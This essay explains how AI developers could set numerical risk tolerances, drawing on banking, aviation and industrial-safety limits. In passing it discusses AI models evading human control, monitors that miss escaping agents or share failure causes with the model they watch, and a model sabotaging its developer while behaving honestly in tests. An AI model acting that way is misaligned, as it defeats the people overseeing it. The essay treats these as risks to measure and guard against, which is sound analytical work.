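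An obvious weakness of the specimen is that it promises numbers for unfairness and fraud, but for weapons it offers only "the small risk that they missed something". People who might die from that risk would want to know how small it is, so a serious statement would need a figure there too, even a rough one.

### Why "zero tolerance" does not help

No company that releases a model can live up to a statement of zero tolerance for bias, misuse and loss of control, though such a statement would be simpler to write. If a chatbot holds 10 million conversations a day and one in a million harms somebody, ten people are harmed every day. The company could eliminate these harms only by switching the chatbot off, and no employee will think the directors meant that. Each team will therefore keep choosing its own level of tolerance above zero, without guidance from the statement and perhaps without telling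 anyone.

A limit of zero does work for a company's own actions. The imaginary bank has promised to stay out of currency trading, and it can keep that promise perfectly. A developer can likewise promise never to run its agents with the monitor switched off.

Engineers can also work with firm rules about how a system fails. Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. Engineers can design for this demanding goal by backing up each safeguard with a second one, but nobody can design a general-purpose model to meet a goal of "no harm".

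### Power's objection

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, thought the problem was more fundamental than wording. In "The risk management of nothing" (2009), he argued that an overly simple idea of risk appetite was part of the intellectual failure behind the financial crisis. In his view, a large organisation does not have a single appetite that its directors can write down. Traders, lawyers and directors want different things, and the amount of risk the firm takes results from their dealings with one another, which involve values as much as measurements.

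He also objected that enterprise risk management had come to serve auditors' needs, so firms produced records of who had checked what. The records reassured everybody, but they dealt with risks inside each firm and did little about the ways firms depended on one another. At worst, they gave a false sense of security while the firm managed no risk at all.

Later evidence from banks mostly supports him. Some firms had a framework but could not name a decision it had shaped, as his argument would lead one to expect. American regulators have since accepted part of the complaint too. The OCC's 2025 notice cites Jeremy Newell's 2023 testimony to Congress, given after a series of bank failures, in which he criticised supervisors for examining processes and policies instead of the underlying financial risks. In 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation told their examiners to concentrate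 on material financial risks over process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*.

A risk appetite statement is useful even if the people at a company don't share a single appetite. Campos and colleagues point out that AI developers who never state how much risk they accept still set a level implicitly when they choose their safeguards, and most outsiders can't tell what it is. The imaginary developer has accepted the 500 scam messages a month that get past its filter, even if nobody at the company chose that number. The number may have come out of a dispute between the fraud and sales teams and match no one's view, but it still determines how many people receive the messages. Once the company puts it in writing, a director or a journalist can ask why it isn't lower, say 200.

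A company can still write down its risk appetite and then ignore it, which is the complaint about paperwork. As a partial remedy, the Financial Stability Board suggests that supervisors ask how the appetite influenced a firm's decisions, and read board minutes for signs that directors merely rubber-stamped managers' proposals. It also wants firms to compare the directors' view of risk with that of employees, for example through surveys. If an AI company's directors say they accept almost no risk from unattended agents, a survey might show that half the engineers leave agents unattended every weekend, which the company would not learn from an audit trail.

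The Board's approach is closer to Power's than it may seem, because it describes setting the appetite as an iterative process that requires continuing dialogue throughout the firm. A developer could apply both by treating the statement as the current result of a debate among its staff and reopening that debate whenever a decision shows that the wording was wrong.

His point about connections between firms is harder to deal with, because a risk appetite statement covers one company and the people at risk are exposed to risks from all of them.

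### Who may decide for strangers

A bank's directors can claim some authority to set its risk appetite, because the shareholders who elected them lose money first. The Financial Stability Board asks them to consider their customers' interests too. An AI developer's customers are often the wrong people to consult, because others bear the risk. When an employer uses a model to score job applications, the employer is the customer and the applicant has no say. Someone who dies in an epidemic that began with a chatbot's advice may never have used a chatbot.

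Campos and colleagues define risk tolerance as the level of risk that society is willing to accept, so they argue that regulators should, in principle, set it through a democratic process. Their model is aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration, rather than aircraft makers, decided that catastrophic failures must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

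Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* compared AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. It found that governments set the acceptable level of risk in those four industries and companies have to show that they meet it, while AI developers mostly governed themselves. Even California's SB 53 does not limit the probability of catastrophe that a developer may accept.

Leaving the decision to regulators has practical advantages as well as democratic ones. All companies have to meet the same standard, so a developer does not lose customers to reckless competitors by being careful. Regulators' pay also does not depend on when a model is released.

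But regulators tend to act late. Behrens and Özcan note that several industries got risk thresholds only after an accident that caught the public's attention. The US government first adopted safety rules for its own dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed. Aviation regulators also had many years of crashes to learn from and could test an engine on a stand until it broke. Nobody has a comparable record for loss of control, and if regulators wait for one before setting a threshold, it will come too late for the worst cases.

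National regulators also answer only to their own voters. Behrens and Özcan report that the United States limits the chance of serious damage to a reactor core to one in 10,000 per reactor each year, that the French limit is ten times stricter, and that British regulators rely less on numbers and more on whether further safety measures would cost too much for their benefit. These differences are tolerable when most of the people near a reactor live in the country that licensed it. But an engineered virus released in California would reach people in Indonesia who had no vote on how much risk to accept.

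Until regulators set an acceptable level of risk, developers will continue to set it themselves, because they cannot release a model without accepting some risk. Campos and colleagues want developers to state the level openly, consult the public, follow regulators' guidance where it exists, and justify any large departure from what other industries allow, for instance with a cost-benefit analysis. That seems the best available arrangement, but it does not give the company's choice much authority, because a developer can consult widely and still pick the level it wanted all along.

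Consultation is more useful for deciding how much harm is tolerable than for estimating how likely it is. Members of the public can say whether they would accept more scam messages to keep a chatbot that answers freely, or how much unfairness in hiring is too much, but they have no special insight into how often a monitor will miss an escaping agent. A company could ask recent job applicants about its tolerance for bias, which would at least include people who bear the harm.

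Catastrophic risk is much harder to ask about. If a developer asks people what yearly chance of a global disaster they would accept, they can sensibly answer "none", which returns the developer to zero tolerance. A better survey would offer choices with drawbacks on both sides, such as whether to accept a one-year delay to a model that might speed up medical research in order to halve the chance of disaster. The answers would still depend on the developer's own estimates of the benefit and the risk, and the developer has an interest in both.

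A sensible division would have technical experts, preferably including some from outside the company, estimate the risk. Regulators would hear from the public and then set the most risk that any developer may accept, though a company could choose a stricter limit for itself. For harms such as unfair scoring, a developer's own statement may be enough for now, since outsiders can measure the result and the company can often correct it. Nobody can correct a catastrophe afterwards, so there a developer's published figure is most useful as something for a government to overrule.

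A government also has to deal with the combined risk from all developers, which no single company's directors can control. If five developers each accept a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chances are independent, the public faces a nearly 5% chance of at least one catastrophe each year, even if all five keep to their statements.

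## Setting tolerances for frequent harms

In its risk appetite statement, the imaginary developer promised to publish one tolerance for unfair hiring scores and another for everyday misuse. Both harms happen often enough that the company can count them and check every week whether they are within the tolerances. Before it starts counting, it has to decide what counts as an event, what to divide the number of events by, how to measure the rate, which levels call for action, and what to do at each level.

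### From an event to a limit

When a chatbot talks with people who are thinking about suicide, its developer could count replies that give information about methods to someone who has mentioned wanting to die, or that encourage the person's despair. "Unsafe reply" is too vague to count.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who graded replies to users in distress agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Suppose two reviewers grade 100 replies, both reject 10, and they disagree about 25. The company would count 10 bad replies if both reviewers must reject a reply, and 35 if one rejection is enough. Either rule is acceptable, but a company that switched from the second to the first could report 71% fewer bad replies without changing the model.

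The choice of denominator also matters. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that the same share showed signs of unusual emotional attachment to it. The corresponding shares of messages were 0.05% and 0.03%, though the 0.05% figure also covers vaguer signs. Counting people is more useful here, because one person in distress may send 200 messages in a night. For hiring, the natural denominator is the number of decisions, since each one can keep someone from getting a job.

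The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted the percentages into numbers of people. With about 800 million weekly users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people a week, and the 0.07% who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania are 560,000. These people were in distress, but ChatGPT did not necessarily harm them. Measuring the harm also requires knowing how many of them got a bad reply.

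Nobody can read all the conversations, so the company needs software to find the relevant ones. Even good software raises many false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose 500 messages in a million show signs of suicidal thinking. A detector finds 450 of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other messages, or about 1,000. More than two-thirds of its 1,450 flags are then false alarms. Reviewers can correct for these by checking a sample of the flagged messages. Estimating how many the detector missed is much harder, because the 50 missed messages are among almost a million unflagged ones.

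The measured rate also has a margin of error. Suppose the limit is 10 harmful replies per million conversations, and reviewers find 8 in a random sample of a million. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate is 3.4 to 15.8 per million, so the company can't tell whether it is within its limit. If it samples ten million and finds 80, the interval narrows to between 6.3 and just under 10, and the company can be fairly confident that it is within the limit. Comparing the limit with the top of the interval, rather than with the measured rate, gives managers a reason to pay for better measurement.

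A warning level below the limit gives staff time to act before they have to do anything drastic. The imaginary developer might write down its decisions like this:

| Event | Measured per | Warning level and response | Limit and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two job applications that differ only in the name get clearly different scores | Pair tested | 0.5%: test a fresh sample and look for the cause | 1%: withdraw the model from hiring |
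| A scam message gets past the filter | Month | 700: move an engineer to the filter | 1,000: restrict bulk sending |
| A harmful reply to someone who has mentioned suicide | Million conversations | 6: review recent changes to the model | 10: send all such conversations to a safer model |

Choosing these levels takes judgment, because no formula produces them. A sensible approach is to consider how each event affects the person harmed and what it would take to prevent the next one. Last month's rate is a poor guide, because a limit set just above the current rate lets the team carry on as before.

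### One in 100,000

At a rate of ten harmful replies per million conversations, or one in 100,000, a chatbot that holds one billion conversations a day would give 10,000 harmful replies a day, or 3.65 million a year. Its maker could still truthfully advertise that 99.999% of conversations were free of harmful replies, which sounds very safe.

Directors should set the tolerance as a number of harmful events and use it to calculate a maximum rate for engineers, who can reduce the rate but do not control how many people use the chatbot. If the directors will accept 5,000 harmful replies a day, the engineers must keep the rate below one in 200,000 at a billion conversations a day, and below one in 400,000 if traffic doubles.

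Directors should have to vote to raise the limit on total harms, whatever the type of harm, instead of letting it rise with traffic. When the people who bear the risk also benefit, twice as many bad replies may be acceptable if twice as many people get good advice. That argument is much weaker for fraud, since the victims may never have used the chatbot.

### What a clean test proves

A new model has no traffic to sample before release, so the developer has to rely on tests. A model that gives a harmful reply in one of every 500 conversations would still pass 1,000 tests in a row about 14% of the time.

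If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, a developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A model that fails at a rate of p has a (1 − p)^n chance of passing all n tests. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

If a model gives no harmful replies in 1,000 tests, the developer can be 95% confident that its true rate of harmful replies is below about 0.3%. At a billion conversations a day, a rate just under that would mean almost 3 million harmful replies daily. To support a limit of one in 100,000 with the same confidence, the developer needs about 300,000 tests with no harmful replies, or about 474,000 if the model fails one.

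A person grading one reply a minute would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work, to grade 300,000 replies. An automated grader is faster but makes mistakes. If it misses a fifth of harmful replies, the developer needs 375,000 clean tests to support the same claim.

The tests also have to be independent and resemble real use. If a developer writes 300 questions and rewords each one a thousand times, it has closer to 300 independent tests than 300,000, because a model that handles one version well will probably handle the others.

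Developers often choose hard test questions on purpose, which helps them find weaknesses but makes the results a poor estimate of how often failures occur in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on its safety tests do not represent average traffic, because the company built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. OpenAI later expanded the card's alignment section to say that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. To enforce a limit on how often a harm occurs, a developer also needs tests drawn at random from realistic conversations.

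### When the average passes and a group fails

Suppose 100,000 qualified people apply for jobs through the developer's hiring product, and the limit allows the model to wrongly reject up to 2% of them. The model rejects 1% of the 95,000 applicants in the larger group, or 950 people, and 8% of the 5,000 in the smaller group, or 400 people. In total it wrongly rejects 1,350 people, or 1.35%. This is within the limit, even though the model is eight times as likely to reject a qualified applicant from the smaller group as one from the larger group.

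An update could raise the rate of harm in a smaller group while lowering the overall rate. If the rate fell to 0.8% in the larger group and rose to 10% in the smaller one, the overall rate would drop to 1.26%, and a manager who saw only the average would miss the increase in the smaller group.

This is why the developer's statement refers to the gap between groups. But the company could meet a limit on the gap by wrongly rejecting 8% of every group, so it also needs a limit on the rate of wrongful rejections within each group.

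Group limits require more data. If the smaller group makes up 5% of 300,000 random tests, finding no failures in its 15,000 tests shows only that its failure rate is below one in 5,000. The developer can solve this by testing equal numbers from each group, as long as it knows which groups to look for. Ten languages, five age bands and two sexes already make 100 possible groups.

With so many groups, some will seem to fail by chance. If a check raises a false alarm 5% of the time, it will flag about five of the 100 combinations even when the model treats everyone equally. When hiring results reach the warning level, the developer therefore tests a fresh sample, because real differences will usually show up again and most accidental ones will not.

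### Harmful answers and wrongful refusals

The easiest way to meet a limit on harmful answers is to have the model refuse more often. Suppose a million conversations include 100 requests for help with a scam. A strict filter stops 95 of them and blocks 20,000 harmless requests, while a looser one stops 80 and blocks 2,000. The strict filter stops 15 more scam requests but also blocks 18,000 more harmless ones, or 1,200 for each scam request. That is probably too many if the scam is a clumsy phishing email, but it would be clearly worth it if the 15 requests were for help making a virus.

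When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the safeguards conservatively and openly accepted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that two months after the release, the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but kept them for virology and toxicology. Anthropic remained cautious about cybersecurity in September, when its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explained that Fable's filters would keep blocking some harmless uses because the new model was better at hacking.

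OpenAI has made a similar choice about violence. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) describes rules under which ChatGPT will withhold practical weapons information from teenagers, even when a question looks harmless. ChatGPT will also give users of every age less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking. As a result, some historians and worried parents will get worse answers.

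A better model can handle harmful requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra does both compared with its predecessor. But once a model is finished, its developer still has to decide how strict the filter should be, so the developer should also set a limit on wrongful refusals. Otherwise, the safety team could meet all its other limits by making the chatbot refuse almost everything.

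### What developers publish

Developers now publish a lot about frequent harms, but none appears to have published a limit for any of them. OpenAI's work on mental health comes closest to the procedure above. The company defines a problem, measures it, checks its definitions with outside experts, changes the model and measures again, but the process has no step for deciding how much harm is too much.

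The numbers also omit the overall rate of unsatisfactory replies, which is needed to set a limit. OpenAI estimated that an update in October 2025 cut unsatisfactory replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it did not say whether they fell from 20% to 7%, for example, or from 2% to 0.7%. If each of the 1.2 million people a week got one reply, the first drop would leave 84,000 unsatisfactory replies a week and the second 8,400. OpenAI did report that its score on a set of more than 1,000 conversations rose from 77% to 91%, but it chose those conversations to be hard, so the 9% failure rate does not show how often replies fail overall.

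More recent reports mostly compare each model with the one before. OpenAI checked GPT-6 Astra's behaviour towards teenagers in six areas, including self-harm and eating disorders, and found it better than its predecessor in all six. The company refers to a "safety bar" when describing its general safety tests but gives no number for it.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 summarises its results in the same way. Compared with Claude Opus 5, the model did about as well on child safety and mental health and was slightly more even-handed on political prompts. It did worse in long conversations about surveillance and influence operations. Even-handedness is useful to measure, but a model could treat both political parties alike and still rate job applicants lower because of their names.

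Comparing a model with its predecessor is a weak substitute for a limit because small declines add up. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 0.5% of test questions, and each of the next five models does 0.1 percentage points worse than the one before, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The last will give harmful replies twice as often as the original. Stelling and colleagues see a related danger in developers' frameworks for catastrophic risks. Several of these frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, which could allow standards to slip across the whole industry.

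Figures on fraud and abuse are even harder to interpret. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra acts more safely when people ask it to help with fraud, but gives no rate. The company tends to describe influence operations one at a time. For example, its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a network that promoted a supposed think tank and seems to have reached few people. Constantin reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but outsiders can't tell whether that is a lot without knowing how many threatening conversations the company found.

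This may improve soon. Sina's *OpenAI将于2027年初发布首份安全报告* (2026) says OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, which will cover the second half of 2026 and how well the company's safeguards work. The report would be an obvious place to state a limit.

### Wells Fargo's one per cent

Wells Fargo, a large American bank, overlooked a frequent harm for more than a decade despite having plenty of figures. Its retail arm, the Community Bank, set sales goals that many branches could not meet, so thousands of employees opened accounts without customers' permission. The Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report* puts the number of these accounts at as many as 2.1 million. In 2016, the bank agreed to pay $185 million to settle the authorities' investigations.

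Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) contains the findings of the bank's independent directors, who investigated with a law firm's help. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017), a commentary published the same month by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, calls such inquiries only nominally independent. The directors had a reason to blame managers rather than the board, but their evidence about the managers is strong because much of it comes from the managers' own emails.

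By late 2013 the chief executive, John Stumpf, knew that the Community Bank was dismissing about 1,000 people a year, roughly 1% of its staff, for breaking sales rules. He took this as good news because he believed the other 99% were doing their jobs properly. The executive in charge of the sales goals found it "mind boggling" that the figure was so low. The chief operational risk officer also thought the figure was low and stable, and saw no cause for alarm.

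They were looking at the wrong event and the wrong denominator. The 1% was the share of employees the bank had caught, but the harm to customers depended on how many accounts had been opened without their request. The bank dismissed about 5,300 people between January 2011 and March 2016, one for roughly every 400 suspect accounts. Managers also defined harm as fees and penalties. Most of the unused accounts cost the customer nothing, so the misuse of people's names and personal details hardly counted.

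The bank dealt with each case separately because each was small. Its human resources department had a lot of information about sales abuses but no way to combine it. In 2004, an internal investigator noted that cases of sales manipulation were on course to reach 680 that year, up from 63 in 2000. Eight years later, the sales goals executive assured a risk committee that sales of unsuitable products were "managed within acceptable tolerance rates". According to Wells Fargo, the presentation lacked metrics.

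The total took even longer to reach the board. In May 2015 its risk committee heard that the Community Bank had dismissed 230 people, although the committee had asked for the overall figure. The bank had dismissed 1,327 in 2014 alone. The directors learned of the 5,300 dismissals from the settlements in September 2016.

The bank set a threshold for a quality measure, the share of new accounts that received more than a token deposit. From 2010, district managers risked losing part of their bonuses if it fell below 85%. By September 2012, the share was about 77% for the whole Community Bank and 71% in Florida. Arizona's manager told a subordinate to keep branches above a guideline of 87.5% but not to aim for 100%, because that would mean missing sales. Some employees faked the deposits by moving customers' money between accounts.

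An AI developer's staff could easily lower the measured rate of harmful replies without making the replies any safer, by making the detector less sensitive. So someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the rate should control the detector and check samples of the replies it lets through.

Limits on single incidents would not have caught the problem at Wells Fargo, since no single account was worth a director's attention. Suppose the imaginary developer tells its directors about any fraud that costs a victim more than $100,000. Each month, 500 scam messages get past its filter, and 100 of them succeed, costing their victims $2,000 each. The victims would lose $2.4 million a year, but the developer would not report any of these frauds to its directors.

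The company should keep the rule for single incidents, because one very large fraud or one death deserves an investigation whatever the average is. But it also needs a limit on the total. Constantin reports that in October 2026 OpenAI announced plans to add up incidents for each user. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation that shows a fixation on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if that happens several times. A developer also has to add up incidents across all its users and give the directors the total on fixed dates, whether or not anyone finds it alarming.

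## Setting tolerances for catastrophic harms

The imaginary developer promised not to release a model that could help an amateur build a weapon capable of mass killing, and accepted "only the small risk" that its testers had missed something. It can't estimate that risk by counting cases, as it does with scam messages, because there have been none and it hopes there never will be. Aircraft makers and chemical plants have the same difficulty, but their regulators have still set numerical limits.

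### One failure in a billion hours

*AC 25.1309-1B*, a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advisory circular for aircraft designers, sorts system failures by severity, from no safety effect through minor, major and hazardous to catastrophic. From major upwards, each step in severity makes the permitted rate 100 times lower. A major failure, such as one that leaves the crew with much more work, may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours. A hazardous failure, which might kill a few of the people on board, may happen once in 10 million hours, and a catastrophic one, which usually destroys the aircraft, once in a billion.

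The last figure comes from dividing up a total. As the International Federation of Airworthiness explains, the objective for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident in 10 million hours. A typical large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal crash, so each gets a hundredth of the total, or one in a billion hours. An AI developer should likewise set a total tolerance before dividing it among the routes to catastrophe. Otherwise, ten risks that each look acceptable may add up to an unacceptable total.

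By the rule of three, showing directly that an aircraft system fails no more than once in a billion hours would take 3 billion hours of flying without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Engineers instead measure the failure rates of the parts and combine them. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation doesn't hold if a single fire can disable both, so the FAA circular has a section on common causes. A developer that relies on a model's training and on a separate monitor also has to worry that one cause could defeat both, especially if it builds the monitor from a copy of the model being watched.

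### From fifty deaths to a million

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), proposes in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* to treat the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated chance of a single accident killing 50 or more people is above one in 5,000 a year.

The figure comes from a dispute about Canvey Island, on the Thames, where people lived beside large industrial installations. Parliament discussed the risk, and after some improvements ministers judged it just tolerable. HSE warns that the limit applies directly only to major industrial sites and may not suit even a burst dam or a crush in a stadium. Applying it to AI is therefore a thought experiment, though a useful one.

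Risk analysts extend such a limit with a line, F(N) = C/N^a. F(N) is the highest acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills N or more people, C sets the height of the line, and a sets how steeply it falls. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter in an engineering textbook, calls the line risk neutral when a is 1 and risk averse when a is 2. An accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times less likely if a is 1, and 100 times less likely if a is 2.

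A million deaths is 20,000 times as many as 50. If a = 1, the limit falls by a factor of 20,000, from one in 5,000 to one in 100 million a year (10^-8). If a = 2, it falls by a factor of 20,000 squared, to one in 2 trillion (5 × 10^-13).

The exponent a represents how much worse it is for people to die together than separately. With a = 1, a site exactly on the line would cause as many deaths a year, on average, in accidents that kill 100,000 to a million people as in accidents that kill 50 to 500. With a = 2, the larger accidents would cause only 1/2,000 as many deaths as the smaller ones. A society that chooses a = 2 will therefore spend far more to prevent a death in a huge disaster than in a small one.

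There is a case for extra aversion to large accidents, because a disaster that kills a million people may also destroy the hospitals and governments that would help the survivors. But the money spent on preventing such disasters might have saved more lives if it had gone to preventing small accidents. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, assumed a = 1 and told inspectors to rely on expected deaths, because research had questioned building extra aversion into the formula. According to the textbook chapter *Flood risk evaluation*, the Netherlands uses a = 2 and C = 10^-3 for industrial sites. For 50 deaths, this gives a limit of one in 2.5 million a year, 500 times stricter than the British limit.

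HSE also limits the risk to each person. It suggests that nobody outside the workforce should face more than a one in 10,000 chance of death a year from an activity imposed on them for society's benefit. This limit is almost useless for a disaster that kills a random million of the world's 8 billion people, because each person's risk is so small that the disaster could have an 80% chance of happening every year and still comply. For a disaster that kills everyone, each person's chance of dying in it equals the chance of the disaster. A developer that accepted a 1% yearly chance of human extinction would therefore exceed the British limit by a factor of 100, regardless of the exponent chosen.

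### From a tolerance to a test score

An engineer given only a tolerance of one in 100 million a year doesn't know what to do to meet it. Campos and colleagues describe how to turn such a figure into something staff can measure.

The developer first states the tolerance. Where severity is hard to measure, this can be a maximum probability for a scenario described in words. One illustration is a 10% yearly chance that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. That would be alarming as a real tolerance, since it allows an attack about once a decade. The developer then builds a risk model by breaking the scenario into steps and estimating how likely each one is.

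The developer uses the risk model to set thresholds for two kinds of indicator. A key risk indicator is a measurement that signals how high the risk is, such as a score on a test of dangerous skills. A key control indicator is a measurement that signals how well a safeguard works, such as the share of attacks that get past it. The developer pairs the thresholds, so that if the model reaches a certain score, the safeguard has to reach a certain standard. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, would need a particular level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%.

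Suppose the imaginary developer sets its tolerance for a biological attack that its model made possible at a one in 1,000 chance per year. Its experts estimate that 100 people a year will make a determined attempt to get the model's help. They also estimate how likely a person with that help is to succeed in an attack, for each score the model might get on a test of laboratory skills.

| Score on the test | Chance of success with the model's help | Share of attempts the safeguards may let through |
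|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
| 60% | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 80% | 1 in 100 | 0.1% |

In the middle row, one of the 100 people gets past the safeguards and has a one-in-1,000 chance of success, so the risk equals the tolerance. Any two of the tolerance, the score and the strength of the safeguards determine the third. Campos and colleagues observe that few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so a developer usually has to take their strength as given and vary the model's abilities. If the best available filter lets 1% of attempts through, this developer can't release a model that scores above 60%.

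Somebody who steals the model can run it without the filter, so Campos and colleagues also want an indicator of how well the company contains the model. For models able to cause harm by themselves, they add a third requirement, which is evidence that the model won't do so. They say nobody could yet supply that evidence with high confidence in early 2025. They also want developers to watch for changes outside the company. If criminals start using language models much more, the estimate of 100 attempts is out of date, even if the developer's model hasn't changed.

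A tolerance of one in 1,000 is very lax, five times the chance HSE allows for an accident that kills 50 people. If the weapon could kill a million people and the developer adopted the one-in-100-million limit, even the weakest model in the table would need safeguards that let through no more than one determined attempt in a million. To show that by testing, the developer would need skilled people to make 3 million independent attacks without a single success. It would have to combine several safeguards, as aircraft engineers do, restrict the model to people it trusts, or admit that it accepts much more risk than a chemical plant is allowed to.

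Most developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they say a model needs stronger safeguards, without first setting a risk tolerance. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that a limit on risk is more principled, but that developers can't yet evaluate risk as reliably as they can test capabilities. It recommends that a company first decide how much risk is too much, use that to help set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds for its decisions.

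A capability threshold alone doesn't show how much risk a developer will tolerate. Two developers could both tighten their safeguards at a score of 60%, one because it accepts a one-in-100 chance of disaster and the other because it accepts one in a million. Their policies would look identical unless they also specified how good the safeguards had to be.

### What developers have published

Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers should state in advance how they will decide whether a severe risk is acceptable. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the criteria must be measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and a developer should release a model only if all severe risks are acceptable. Developers must also justify their approach and leave a safety margin in case their estimates are wrong or a safeguard fails, according to a summary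 by the Future of Life Institute.

The developer itself chooses the acceptable level of risk. Fixing the tiers in advance is useful because it stops the developer from relaxing them just before a launch, but the developer can still choose lax tiers at the start.

OpenAI has three tiers for weapons. In the middle tier, a model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. In the top tier, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help. In the top tier for loss of control, a model is so stealthy that monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory.

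As a safety margin, OpenAI may treat a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule this out, even without direct evidence. It also treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since better tools may bring out more. Staff must record why the remaining risk is acceptable and which foreseeable changes would invalidate that reasoning. These are sensible ways to handle uncertainty, but OpenAI still names no acceptable probability. Its tiers mark abilities that could "meaningfully increase" the risk of severe harm, which could describe an increase from one in a million to two in a million as well as one from 1% to 2%.

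Anthropic recommends that every leading developer make a "strong argument" for safety once its models reach certain thresholds. For known chemical and biological weapons, the argument should show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For models with wide access to sensitive systems, the argument should show that the models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. Anthropic expects to meet both standards but does not guarantee that it will.

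Anthropic sets numerical thresholds for one capability, the automation of AI research. It will consider AI research automated if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly the reason. It does not quantify "significantly" or how strong an argument has to be.

Suppose the directors are 95% sure that an argument for safety is correct, and think there would be a 10% chance of catastrophe if it were wrong. Even if the argument proves that the risk is zero whenever its assumptions hold, it leaves a 0.5% chance of catastrophe, which is 500,000 times the one-in-100-million limit. To meet the limit, the directors could be wrong about such arguments at most once in 10 million times, and no group of people has that record on any difficult subject.

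xAI, which makes the Grok models, used to publish numbers. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, the company would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. For loss of control, the model had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie.

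At xAI's rate of one answer in 20 attempts, people can still get an answer by asking repeatedly. If every attempt is independent, somebody who rewords a question 50 times has a 92% chance of getting at least one answer. Suppose 100 people a year seriously try this and 92 succeed. If an answer gives each of them a one-in-10,000 chance of making a working weapon, the yearly risk is almost 1%. If the chance is one in a million, the yearly risk is about one in 11,000. xAI's number is compatible with both risks because it measures a safeguard and isn't tied to any estimate of harm.

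The MASK threshold implies no probability. A model that lied in 49% of the tests would have passed, and so would a model that planned to sabotage its developer but was clever enough to be honest in tests. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. The post also points out that xAI dismissed concerns about the MASK results of a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, because few people would use it as a general assistant. The published rule had no exception for coding models.

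xAI has now dropped both numbers. In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June, the company says it reviews "risk tiers" and adds "appropriate safety margins", but it doesn't set out the tiers. The sentence containing both phrases is identical to one in the framework OpenAI published a month earlier. xAI may have measurable tiers that it hasn't published. Still, outsiders could check and criticise the old numbers, poor as they were, which they can't do with the new wording.

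### How small additions make a large total

Marginal risk is only the risk that one developer's model adds. Absolute risk is all the risk that remains after safeguards, whether from one model or from the whole industry. A developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk while the absolute risk keeps growing.

Suppose the models already on the market create a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, and each new release raises the current chance by a tenth. The first release raises it from 1% to 1.1%, which seems too small an increase to justify a delay. After ten releases the chance is 2.6%, and after 20 it is 6.7%. Five developers releasing two models each per year would reach 20 releases in two years. Each developer could still say that its latest model made only a slight difference, because it measured the model against a market that the others' releases had just made more dangerous.

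Marginal risk can even be zero for every company. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, any of which could help a terrorist make the same weapon, and the chance of an attack is 1% a year. If one company withdraws its model, the terrorist uses another, so the chance stays at 1%. This is true for each company, so the five marginal risks add up to zero, even though the attack would be impossible if all five withdrew their models.

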